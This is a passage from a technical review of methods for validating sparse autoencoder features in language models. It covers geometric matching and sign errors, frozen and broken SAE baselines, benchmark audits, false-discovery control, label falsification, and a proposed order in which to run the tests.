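Bal argues that the good SAE learned one feature per shared axis, and that better training cannot remove the resulting silent matches. But an SAE with only one feature on the line could not reconstruct concept B. In the simplified case, it would reconstruct h = −2d as zero, leaving all of B in the reconstruction error. Training penalises that error, and an SAE with 128 features for 32 concepts has room for a second feature pointing the other way. It might still fail to learn one, since TopK training can leave features permanently inactive.

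Bal's matching rule could also miss a second feature. If another feature had a cosine of +0.9990 to concept 8, the rule would still choose feature 78, whose absolute cosine is 0.9997, and the audit would report concept 8 as undetected even though a feature fired for it. Listing the best positive match for each concept would show whether this happened.

Theory suggests that two features are the better solution. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out the ideal dictionary for data on a line when activations can't be negative and training penalises their sum. When the penalty is very small, the decoder's bias settles at the median of the data. If more than half of the data sits at one end of the range, the median is there too, and one feature pointing away from it can represent the rest. Otherwise the data lies on both sides of the median, and the ideal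 dictionary has two features with opposite directions.

On a line shared by concepts A and B, the median is zero as long as each is present less than half the time. A lies on one side of the median and B on the other, so the theory predicts two features. Dorrell also trained a dictionary of 30 features on data shaped like a cross, with two lines and four arms. Only four features became active, one for each arm. The theory covers an idealised encoder, not TopK selection, so Bal's SAEs could have learned a worse solution. Even so, the theory counts against the claim that sharing one feature is unavoidable.

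SAEs trained on real language models assign two features to some lines. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examined features that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens in GPT-2 and Gemma models. Most of those that fired on more than 30 per cent had a partner with nearly opposite encoder weights and decoder direction. Each end of such a line has its own feature, so researchers can ablate either feature, or steer towards either end with a positive activation. These features fire far more often than most, so rarer concepts might share lines differently.

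A line with a feature at each end may still represent concepts that vary from text to text. In some Gemma pairs, steering toward one feature shifted the continuation toward whatever idea that feature had been tracking in the same text. A language-model judge compared the continuations with examples of what activated each feature. For the 11 pairs that steered best, the judge found at most about 5 per cent of cases unclear with examples from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent with examples from other texts.

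An encoder can also allow negative activations. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) keeps the activations with the largest absolute values. One of its features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". With such an encoder, concept B in the simplified case would have an activation of −2, and ablation would remove it. *AbsTopK* reports better reconstruction than with TopK or JumpReLU in four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AbsTopK reconstructed worse than TopK in Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, and suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict.

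*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that using two features for each axis doubles the dictionary space it takes up and can split a single coherent direction. This objection is reasonable for "man" and "woman". It applies less well to Bal's pairs, which are unrelated concepts that share a line because the toy model has too few dimensions, so a single signed feature would need two unrelated labels.

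### How many recovered features were silent

Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77 per cent of features in the degraded SAE passed the 0.90 bar but never fired for their concept. The figure is actually the 17 of 22 matched pairs in which the feature never fired, whether or not it passed the bar. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, with a cosine of 0.92. Few others can have passed, because SAEs with these settings recovered an average of 11 per cent of the well-represented concepts across three training seeds, or two or three out of 22. The features that failed the bar are no evidence against the screen, because it had already rejected them.

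Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings that make the results exactly repeatable on one type of computer. The medians in the table also include a few recovered concepts from outside the 22.

| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the feature never fired | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity (95% interval) | 133.8 (107.0–167.4) | 68.3 (22.0–105.9) |
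| Median steering specificity (95% interval) | 37.7 (33.1–41.8) | 16.9 (14.2–21.3) |
| Correlation of cosine with log ablation specificity | 0.859 | 0.471 |

The degraded SAE recovered about a tenth of the concepts in the first run and more than four-fifths in the second. Bal says that the exact counts changed between runs while the qualitative finding held, but the two runs can hardly be measuring the same kind of failure. The first mostly shows features that matched poorly and didn't fire, whereas all five silent matches in the second come from antipodal pairs.

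A screen that required a positive cosine would have rejected all five without running any inputs, and every other recovered feature fired. So in the second run, features that never fired got near-perfect geometric scores only because the screen discarded the cosine's sign. Bal recommends keeping track of the sign.

The one exception appeared when Bal ran the same code on Windows. Tiny rounding differences pushed one more feature over the threshold, with a cosine of 0.924, and it was silent without being part of an antipodal pair. Bal attributes its silence to TopK selecting other features instead. The fired fraction would also be zero if the pre-activation were below zero, so the researcher would have to look at the pre-activation itself to tell the two cases apart.

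The specificities look less impressive when the side effects are summed. At a steering specificity of 37.7, the changes in the 31 other concepts add up to about 82 per cent of the change in the target. At the degraded SAE's median of 16.9, they add up to about 1.8 times the change in the target. For ablation, the sums are 23 and 45 per cent of the change in the target.

The correlations cover only matched features that fired. Cosine similarity accounts for about 74 per cent of the variation in log ablation specificity in the good SAE and 22 per cent in the degraded one. Bal concludes that geometry is least reliable in bad dictionaries, where researchers most need a warning. This is plausible, but it rests on 21 features from one training run and 18 from another. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the degraded SAE's correlation runs from about 0 to 0.77.

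*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test with known answers. It plants 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, some nested inside others. It also matches directions by absolute cosine, but scores firing separately. The absolute cosine between a concept and its closest neighbour averages only about 0.15, so this benchmark can't show how often antipodal pairs cause trouble. Chanin used it to check scores that depend on ablation, and found that one of them ranked SAEs in roughly the reverse of their true order when it ablated many features at once.

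### The census in GPT-2

Bal also applied the audit to a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The SAE has 24,576 features (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*). For each of 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and cartography, Bal wrote eight prompts about the concept and eight without it. Bal then used the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the final token as the concept's direction. Because this direction is only an estimate, Bal lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5.

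Seven of the 83 concepts passed. The matched feature for one of those seven (14 per cent) never fired, but the 95 per cent interval is wide (0.4 to 58 per cent) because there are so few cases. A specificity of 1 means that the intervention changed words related to the concept no more than words related to the other concepts. The median specificity was 1.63 for ablation (interval 0.05 to 5.34) and 2.23 for steering (0.69 to 3.54). Both intervals include 1, so the results don't establish that the typical matched feature has any specific effect.

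Even the one feature that stayed silent may respond to its concept. Bal checked each prompt only at its final token, so eight prompts gave it only eight chances to fire. A feature that fires on the final token of 30 per cent of prompts about its concept would miss all eight about 6 per cent of the time. A beekeeping feature that fires only on the word "hive" in the middle of a prompt would also count as silent.

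Bal hadn't planned to check whether concepts shared a closest feature, but the census showed that feature 14149 was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Its cosines with them were positive for some and negative for others, with absolute values from 0.30 to 0.70. Two other features were each the closest match for five concepts. Bal suggests that the dictionary has too few independent directions to keep distant concepts apart, but acknowledges that the cause might be errors in the estimated directions.

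The estimates seem more likely to be the cause. Two groups of eight prompts will differ in length, punctuation and style as well as topic, and those differences may dominate the estimated direction. Bal found more collisions in a batch that included many prompts built from a single template, which fits this explanation. To check, one could shuffle the prompts between the two groups and see whether feature 14149 is still the closest match.

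### Features that fired but had no effect

Two years earlier, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had found the opposite combination, in which features fired at the right times but intervening on them had no effect. For *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, they trained two-layer language models on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. They had written the grammars, so they knew what information a model would need to represent, but unlike Bal, they didn't know the directions in which the models stored it.

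Their SAEs contained features that tracked the grammar closely. In the arithmetic model, one feature fired only when the sequence needed exactly one more expression to be complete, and in the English model, another fired only on adjectives.

Menon and colleagues then clamped these features while the models generated text. They set the arithmetic feature to its largest observed value, to zero (an ablation), and to the negative of its largest value. They included the negative value in case the feature pointed the opposite way from its label, which also guards against Bal's sign error. In four example prompts, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model produced exactly that many at every setting. Clamping the adjective feature across the same range had practically no effect on the mix of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, or on how often the sentences were grammatical.

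Menon and colleagues concluded that the features were only correlated with the grammar, but their results don't rule out redundancy. Clamping the adjective feature leaves the rest of the SAE's reconstruction in place, including whatever identifies the particular word, and the model's second layer could compute the part of speech from that. The clamped values also never exceeded the feature's largest natural value, so larger ones might have had an effect.

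To fix this, they added a term to the SAE's training loss. The term blends the feature activations of two tokens and penalises the SAE if the model's output differs from the same blend of the two original outputs. After this training, clamping an adjective feature changed the mix of parts of speech as the grammar predicts, with more nouns following. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the mix shifted much.

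The method produced such features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and it failed in the bracket and arithmetic languages. Menon and colleagues point out that in their grammar, what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb doesn't depend on the earlier words. The new loss term rewards features whose effect on the output is close to linear. Counting brackets or expressions depends on attention, which is strongly nonlinear, so training did little to favor features that control the count.

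## Controls, baselines and false positives

A feature that passes a test may still represent nothing in the model if meaningless features would pass too. This is easy to check in toy models. In a language model, researchers can run the same test on a deliberately meaningless control, such as a random direction, and compare the scores.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

The preprint *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that keep part of every feature at or near its random starting value.

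- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions never change, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights never change, and training adjusts the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. To score interpretability, one language model wrote a label for each feature, and a second used the label to predict which of 100 passages activated it. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing measured how accurately the best single feature detected a known concept, such as the language of a text, and chance was again 0.5.

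The causal editing test used the RAVEL benchmark to search for features that can change a city's country without changing its language. The score is the average of cause (how often the target attribute changes) and isolation (how often the other attributes stay the same). The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
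|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline achieved all three results. "Match" is also too strong a word, because across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

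The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and p a useful direction perpendicular to it. The unit vector 0.8r + 0.6p meets the constraint of a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with r, and its cosine with p is 0.6. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the "short" feature in the absorption example had a large effect on the model's answer with a cosine of only 0.12. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction would almost never have a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given true direction. That rules out a close match, but a feature can still partly align with the true direction. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the cosine with p to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681.

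The causal-editing scale is also hard to interpret. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, for an average of about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the frozen ones scored between 0.491 and 0.509. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Scores this close are weak evidence about the features an SAE has learned.

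At layer 12, a search over tens of thousands of features found sets that could change a city's country fairly cleanly, even though every decoder direction had stayed close to a random one. A RAVEL score of 0.72 therefore shows that the dictionary and the search can together edit a fact, but not that the model uses the individual features.

An SAE can also reconstruct its input well without recovering most of the underlying directions. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic data from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, making some concepts far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them for the most common concepts. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of SAEs, and recommend training the three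 baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each measure.

### Deliberately broken SAEs

Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAE benchmarks includes a test with two deliberately broken versions of a published GemmaScope SAE. For the first, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions, so each feature fired as before but wrote another feature's direction. For the second, Chanin used random weights and chose a threshold that kept the usual number of features active.

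| Score | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The first two scores depend only on when features fire, so shuffling the decoder doesn't affect them. The other three involve interventions, and all of them fell. This is compatible with the results of Korznikov and colleagues, because when the encoder or decoder is frozen, training fits the other to it, so each feature's effect still corresponds to the inputs it fires on. Shuffling breaks that correspondence. Intervention scores can therefore be used to rule out an SAE whose encoder and decoder don't match, but they may still be high for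 one whose decoder directions are nearly arbitrary, if the encoder has adapted to them.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses classifiers for four related classes, such as four professions. It ablates the N features whose removal most reduces one classifier's accuracy. The score is that classifier's loss of accuracy minus the average loss in the other three. If accuracy falls by 10 percentage points for the nurse classifier and by an average of 2 for the others, the score is 0.08.

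Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier for profession on data in which profession and gender always coincide. It then ablates the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. SCR therefore measures the effect of ablation on a classifier instead of on the model's output.

Chanin's audit covered these two scores, RAVEL, automated interpretability and two versions of sparse probing. It checked whether each score stays the same when repeated with a new random seed, whether it improves during training and separates different SAEs, and whether it matches the ground truth on synthetic data.

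TPP did badly on all three tests. With ten features removed from one GemmaScope SAE, the standard deviation of its score across repeated runs was 39 per cent of the average. With 500 removed, the TPP score fell as SAEs trained. On artificial data, the ten-feature score had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how closely the decoder matched the true directions. SCR did better at ten features, with a correlation of 0.65, but that correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the artificial concepts fired. SCR also ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

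RAVEL's overall score was much steadier, varying by 0.2 per cent between runs, although the two parts it averages, cause and isolation, varied by 2.8 and 2.5 per cent. Gains in one part must have come with nearly equal losses in the other, so researchers should report both. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against known answers because it requires a real language model. None of the three intervention scores has therefore convincingly passed such a check.

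### Testing thousands of features

Testing many features also produces false positives. If a researcher tests 32,000 irrelevant features at the 5 per cent level, about 1,600 will pass by chance. One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026 workshop) tests features by ablation. The method compares the model's output with and without the feature, one prompt at a time, and accumulates the evidence in an e-value.

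An e-value behaves like the winnings from a bet that is fair if the feature has no effect. The researcher starts with one unit and bets that ablation will do harm. If the feature has no effect, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks the total. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, whereas stopping an ordinary test at a favourable moment would raise its false positive rate.

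In a simplified version of the bet, the researcher multiplies the e-value by 1.5 when ablation lowers the correct answer's logit and by 0.5 when ablation raises it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1. Fifteen ablations in a row that lower the logit multiply the e-value by 1.5¹⁵, or about 438.

The e-BH rule then decides how many features to accept. With K candidates and a target rate of α, it ranks the features by e-value and finds the largest k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least

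K / (αk).

The e-value rule accepts the top k features when each has an e-value of at least n / (αk), where n is the number of candidates and α is the target false discovery rate. Khera had 89 candidates and a 5 per cent target, so a single discovery would need an e-value of at least 1,780, while six discoveries would each need at least 89 / (0.05 × 6), or about 297. The rule remains valid however the features depend on one another, which matters because SAE features often fire together.

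Khera's test accepted six of the 89 features on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task, but this result is harder to judge without the same count for the other 83 features. On artificial data, the test made no false discoveries in ten runs and was better at finding features with larger effects.

This error control applies only to claims that a feature is necessary, and it doesn't help detect redundant features. In the min(1, a + b) example with both features active, the hypothesis that ablating either one alone has no effect is true, so testing more such prompts won't show that the two matter together. Some of the 83 features may be redundant in this way.

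### Knockoffs

On the same data, Khera found no features with Gaussian knockoffs, a method that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) had applied to SAEs. The method creates an artificial counterpart for each feature. These counterparts reproduce the correlations among the real features but add no information about the outcome. A regression uses both sets to predict the outcome, and each feature's score W is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its counterpart's.

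An irrelevant feature is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. For a target rate q, the method finds the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and accepts every feature with a W of at least t.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M on film reviews labelled positive or negative. At a 10 per cent target, the method accepted 129 features. Enkhbayar describes the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature unrelated to sentiment may represent something else. Acceptance shows that a feature helps predict a human label, but not that the model uses it. The guarantee also requires counterparts that match the features' joint distribution, and a Gaussian is a poor fit for activations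 that are mostly zero.

The "1 +" in the formula may explain why Khera found nothing with knockoffs. Even if no feature has a negative score, the ratio is 1 divided by the number of features accepted, so a 5 per cent target requires at least 20 discoveries. If Khera used this version at that level, knockoffs could not have returned only six features.

### Comparing a feature with its matched control

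*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (preprint, October 2026) tested whether features associated with a concept also have a specific effect on it. The study trained TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It used separate text for training the SAEs, labeling the features and testing the labels. Each feature's label was the next token that most exceeded its usual frequency when the feature fired, and the feature passed the screen if that token was more than four times as common as usual.

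All 16 meaningless candidates, including random directions and nearly inactive features, failed this screen. The study then ablated the features with the strongest associations and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. A feature passed if ablation increased the model's prediction error where the feature's token came next, and if that increase exceeded the increase elsewhere by more than 1.96 standard errors.

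Of 405 features that passed the screen and had a matched control, 45 per cent also passed the ablation test. The share ranged from 24 to 58 per cent across the four SAEs. The controls were about as active and were tested in the same way for the same token, but 0.5 per cent of them passed. The association is therefore informative about causal effects, but more than half of the features that passed the screen lacked clear support from ablation.

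The choice of controls may partly explain why they differ from the tested features. A control can be just as active overall but rarely fire where the chosen token comes next, so removing it could hardly affect that token. A stricter control would also fire at those positions. A failed ablation test also doesn't prove that the association is misleading, because other parts of the model may have the same effect as the removed feature.

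### Testing a label by inserting words

A feature can pass every test so far and still have the wrong label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examined features that seem to represent reasoning because they fire more strongly on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. The conference ICML lists the work as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

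Solutions that contain reasoning also contain unusually many words such as "Wait" and "Let", which could activate a feature even if it doesn't represent reasoning. For each of 100 candidate features per setting, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. A feature that represents reasoning shouldn't activate much on the resulting text.

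Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 per cent of the features responded. That range includes increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. Under a stricter threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, 23 to 66 per cent of the features responded in the main settings. An additional control would insert words that don't activate the feature, to measure the effect of disrupting the text.

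For 248 features that didn't respond, a language model wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature and paraphrased reasoning meant not to. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down". The procedure allowed up to ten rounds and may be hard for any feature to pass. Running it on features whose labels nobody disputes would help show whether it is too strict. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread across many features.

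Ablation and steering can't replace this check, because a feature that only promotes the word "Wait" could still affect a model's reasoning, as in the earlier backtracking example. Ma and colleagues also steered with three features and described the changes in test scores as minimal. But one feature lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. Guessing would give about 25 per cent, so steering probably disrupted the model's answers, which would not be evidence for or against the feature's label.

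Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) point out in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic labels can be too broad. If a feature fires only on French recipes, every example that activates it will fit the label "French text". Checking the label against similar French sentences that don't activate the feature would expose the mistake.

### Which controls each test needs

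Geometric screens need a control for the size of the dictionary, because the closest of many directions can be close to a concept by chance. With 128 random directions in the 8 dimensions of Bal's toy model, about 11 per cent of concepts would have a match with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, as many as Bal's degraded SAEs recovered on average in the first run. The problem shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions increases. For the GPT-2 SAE in Bal's census, with 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, the best match among random directions would typically have an absolute cosine of only about 0.15.

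Choosing the feature with the largest measured effect inflates the estimate of that effect. Suppose 1,000 features have no effect and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest measured effect will be about 0.32 on average, but that feature's measured effect will average zero on new prompts. Researchers therefore need separate prompts for choosing a feature and for measuring its effect.

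| Test | What else could pass | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Any feature whose removal changes the hidden state by as much | Features from the same SAE with a similar firing rate and a removed vector of similar length; random directions of that length; held-out prompts |
| Steering | Any sufficiently strong push | Random features and random directions, added at the same length; held-out prompts for scoring after choosing the strength |
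| Geometric screen | The best match in a large dictionary | A random dictionary of the same size; shuffled labels if a probe supplies the reference direction |
| Search for a set of features | A useful combination of arbitrary directions | The same search in SAEs with frozen parts |
| Label | A word or style that usually accompanies the concept | Inserted words, paraphrases and similar text that lacks the concept |

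Uniformly random directions are often too weak a control, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Korznikov and colleagues found that a frozen decoder explained 43 per cent of the variance with uniformly random directions, and 57 per cent with random directions drawn to match the variation in real hidden states. Matched directions are a stricter control for ablation and steering, and researchers can generate them from a sample of hidden states without training another SAE.

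## Combining the measures into one assessment

Ablation, steering and geometric screens can each miss features that another test would find, so several researchers have proposed ways to combine them. Some assess a single feature, others a whole dictionary, and others the strength of evidence for a particular claim.

### Bal's four validation levels

Bal arranges the four measurements from the toy-model audit as levels of evidence about one feature.

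| Level | What a pass supports | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine match | The decoder direction lines up with the concept's direction | Lowest | Whether the feature ever fires for the concept |
| Fired fraction | The feature fires when the concept is present | Near zero | Whether it also fires on unrelated text |
| Ablation specificity | Removing the feature affects this concept more than others | Moderate | What steering does, and what happens on other kinds of input |
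| Signed steering specificity | Pushing along the direction moves this concept more than others | Moderate | Whether the feature responds to the concept |

Passing a higher level doesn't imply passing the lower ones. The five antipodal cases passed the cosine match and the steering test but failed the two levels in between. Bal's advice allows for this by matching the test to the use. A feature used for monitoring needs evidence that it responds to the concept, while one used for steering needs evidence that steering with it works. Bal also advises repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the SAE.

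Ablation matters less for monitoring than Bal's table suggests. A monitor for French text works if the feature fires on French and not on other text, even if no later layer uses the feature. Ablation becomes relevant when the monitor has to track something that affects the model's behavior.

The scheme doesn't measure false alarms, so a feature that fires on every token gets a perfect fired fraction. It also tests features one at a time, which hides redundancy between them, and steers at a single strength.

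### A known task as the yardstick

Makelov and colleagues assess whole dictionaries on a task that researchers already understand. Earlier work on the Mary-and-John task had found that GPT-2 Small relies on three attributes: the name to be given, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of each attribute, they averaged the activations of a model component over the prompts with that value, then subtracted the overall average. This gives a dictionary built with full knowledge of the task, in which

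activation ≈ overall average + u(Mary) + u(John) + u(order).

The test adds u(Mike) − u(Mary) to make the model respond as if the prompt contained "Mike" instead of "Mary". An SAE passes if its features allow equally good edits.

The assessment combines three tests. The approximation test is the first section's check of whether whole reconstructions are sufficient and necessary. In the control test, a search picks up to two features to remove or add to bring the original activation as close as possible to the one from the "Mike" prompt. Edit accuracy is the share of edits that lead to the same next token as inserting the real "Mike" activation. Because the added features keep the activations they had on a real prompt, the edit avoids the very large changes common in steering tests.

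A useless dictionary could score well on accuracy alone. The data use 216 names, so an SAE with 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 features could give every combination of attributes its own feature. Swapping one feature would then always produce the right activation, but only by replacing the representation of every attribute at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction the removed features supplied.

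The interpretation test uses the F1 score to measure how well each feature's firing matches an attribute value. The edits are then repeated with the best-matching features instead of those chosen by the search. If an edit works only with the search's features, the labels don't correspond to the features that matter for the edit.

Standard ReLU SAEs trained on the task did well at approximation but much worse than the supervised dictionary at control, so testing reconstruction cannot replace testing edits. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly, came close to the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs also came close, especially when the search could ignore labels. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse.

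The results outside this task were mixed. In a task about the order of years, swapping two features gave the intended prediction 90 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent with no edit. In a model with 33 million parameters, swapping up to eight features didn't match the supervised edits. The SAEs in that experiment were trained on general text, not the task's prompts.

The method does not measure the effect of removing a single feature or any side effects on unrelated text. It also requires researchers to identify the relevant attributes in advance. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this takes work for each new task and is hardest for open-ended ones.

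### Criteria for what a study may claim

The web page *Case Study* applies 27 validity criteria to SAE features as a class. It groups them under construct, internal, external, measurement and interpretive validity, borrowing from fields such as neuroscience and pharmacology. The criteria include several that Bal's levels lack, such as whether a second training run or a different method finds the same feature, and whether anyone has ruled out other labels. They also include recording side effects at each steering strength, as drug trials do at each dose.

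The page rates the evidence as weak in all five groups. Overall, it rates a typical feature as "Proposed" and the strongest features as "Causally suggestive". But it sets no numerical thresholds or order of testing. It also lists collateral damage as unmeasured, although the studies of steering side effects described earlier did measure it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses only necessity, sufficiency and specificity, leaving out whether the feature detects its concept. It takes low specificity to mean that a feature contains other concepts, but overlap between separate features' directions can also cause low specificity.

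In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence separately for four kinds of claim: what a feature describes, what it predicts, what role it has in the model's computation, and whether it can control a task. For a description, a label based on selected examples is weak evidence, correct predictions on new text are moderate evidence, and a label that holds up against counterexamples and near misses is stronger evidence. Each grade applies to a claim under stated conditions, not to a whole paper. Separate grades make it harder to present a good steering result as proof of a mechanism, but they don't show which test to run first or what resources each would need.

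### Why the order of tests matters

Running every test on every feature is too expensive. For an SAE with 16,384 features, steering each one at eight strengths on 100 prompts takes

16,384 × 8 × 100 = 13,107,200 generations.

Testing one SAE takes about 13 million generations, or about 15 days of computing at ten generations per second. Testing SAEs of this size at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would take about 341 million generations.

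Ablation takes much less compute than steering because ablating a feature has no effect unless the feature fires. If 100 features fire on the final token of each of 100 prompts, ablating them one at a time takes 10,000 runs, and each run predicts only one token. The earlier steps take even less compute because one run of the model covers every feature.

The sequence below starts with the cheapest measures. The costs assume the same SAE, with 100 prompts that contain the concept.

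| Step | Cost | What a negative result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | No model runs, apart from any needed to estimate the concept's direction | A close match to the reference direction |
| 2. Fired fraction | 100 runs, plus 100 on text without the concept | Detection of the concept, and any effect of zero-ablation, on these prompts |
| 3. Gradient estimate | 100 forward and 100 backward passes | A large effect from very small edits |
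| 4. Ablation of single features, then groups | 10,000 runs at the final token; 4,500 more for all pairs among ten features | Dependence on the feature alone, then on the group |
| 5. Signed steering | 800 generations per feature | Control of the measured output at the strengths tested |
| 6. Side effects | Extra measurements on the runs above, plus unrelated text | A claim that the effect is specific |

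The weights come first because they also help set up the later tests. They give the sign for steering, identify which neighbours might need to be ablated together, and show when one feature is the best match for two concepts, as in Bal's antipodal cases.

If a feature's fired fraction is zero on a set of prompts, the researcher can skip ablation on those prompts but still needs to test steering. If the goal is control, the researcher should go straight to step 5.

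The gradient estimate is most useful when there are too many exact tests to run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in one 70-billion-parameter model involves 2.7 billion single-neuron activations. They rank components by their gradient estimates and then test the highest-ranked ones exactly. The exact tests identify components whose estimates were too high, but they are never run on components whose estimates were wrongly near zero.

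Such misses can result from saturation, described in earlier sections, or from cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 2.0 directly but lowers it by 1.5 through a later layer, for a total of +0.5. If the gradient estimates the second effect as −2.0, the estimated total is zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by recalculating the gradient with one layer's contribution blocked at a time and averaging the absolute estimates. That takes one backward pass per layer, or 26 per prompt for Gemma-2-2B.

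Other results support using the gradient to rank features rather than reject them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between model components. The R² was only 0.27, and the estimates were typically about double the exact effects. The errors may be concentrated in a few places, though. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports a GPT-2 test in which four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error, so a few exact tests could correct much of it.

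Ablation comes before steering because it takes less compute and doesn't involve choosing a strength. It also requires recording the feature's natural activations, which give a sensible scale for steering. Side effects vary with steering strength, so researchers measure them last, once they have found a strength that achieves the intended effect.

### Reading a pattern of results

Contradictory results are often more informative than a single failure, because each combination has only a few common explanations.

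| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Strong match, never fires | Opposite sign; splitting or absorption; a threshold or TopK selection blocks it; it fires on other tokens | Check the sign and the pre-activation at every token, then look for other active features along the concept's direction |
| Fires, no ablation effect, steers well | Backup from other features or later layers; an output at its ceiling; a direction that can control the model but that it doesn't normally use | Ablate groups and use the logit difference; then repeat with later layers held fixed |
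| Ablation effect, erratic steering | The effect depends on the prompt, as in copying; steering includes prompts where the feature is inactive; the push is too strong | Separate prompts by whether the feature was active, and repeat with small steps |
| Both effects, poor specificity | The concept is broader than the label; the direction overlaps with others; the edit causes general damage | Compare with random directions of equal length, then test near-miss prompts and remove the overlapping part of the direction |
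| Weak match, both effects strong and specific | A poor reference direction; a feature that has absorbed the concept | Estimate the direction again from new text, and ablate only the part along it |
| Fires, but neither edit has an effect | The model ignores the information; the test measures the wrong output or token | Measure the KL divergence over all later tokens |

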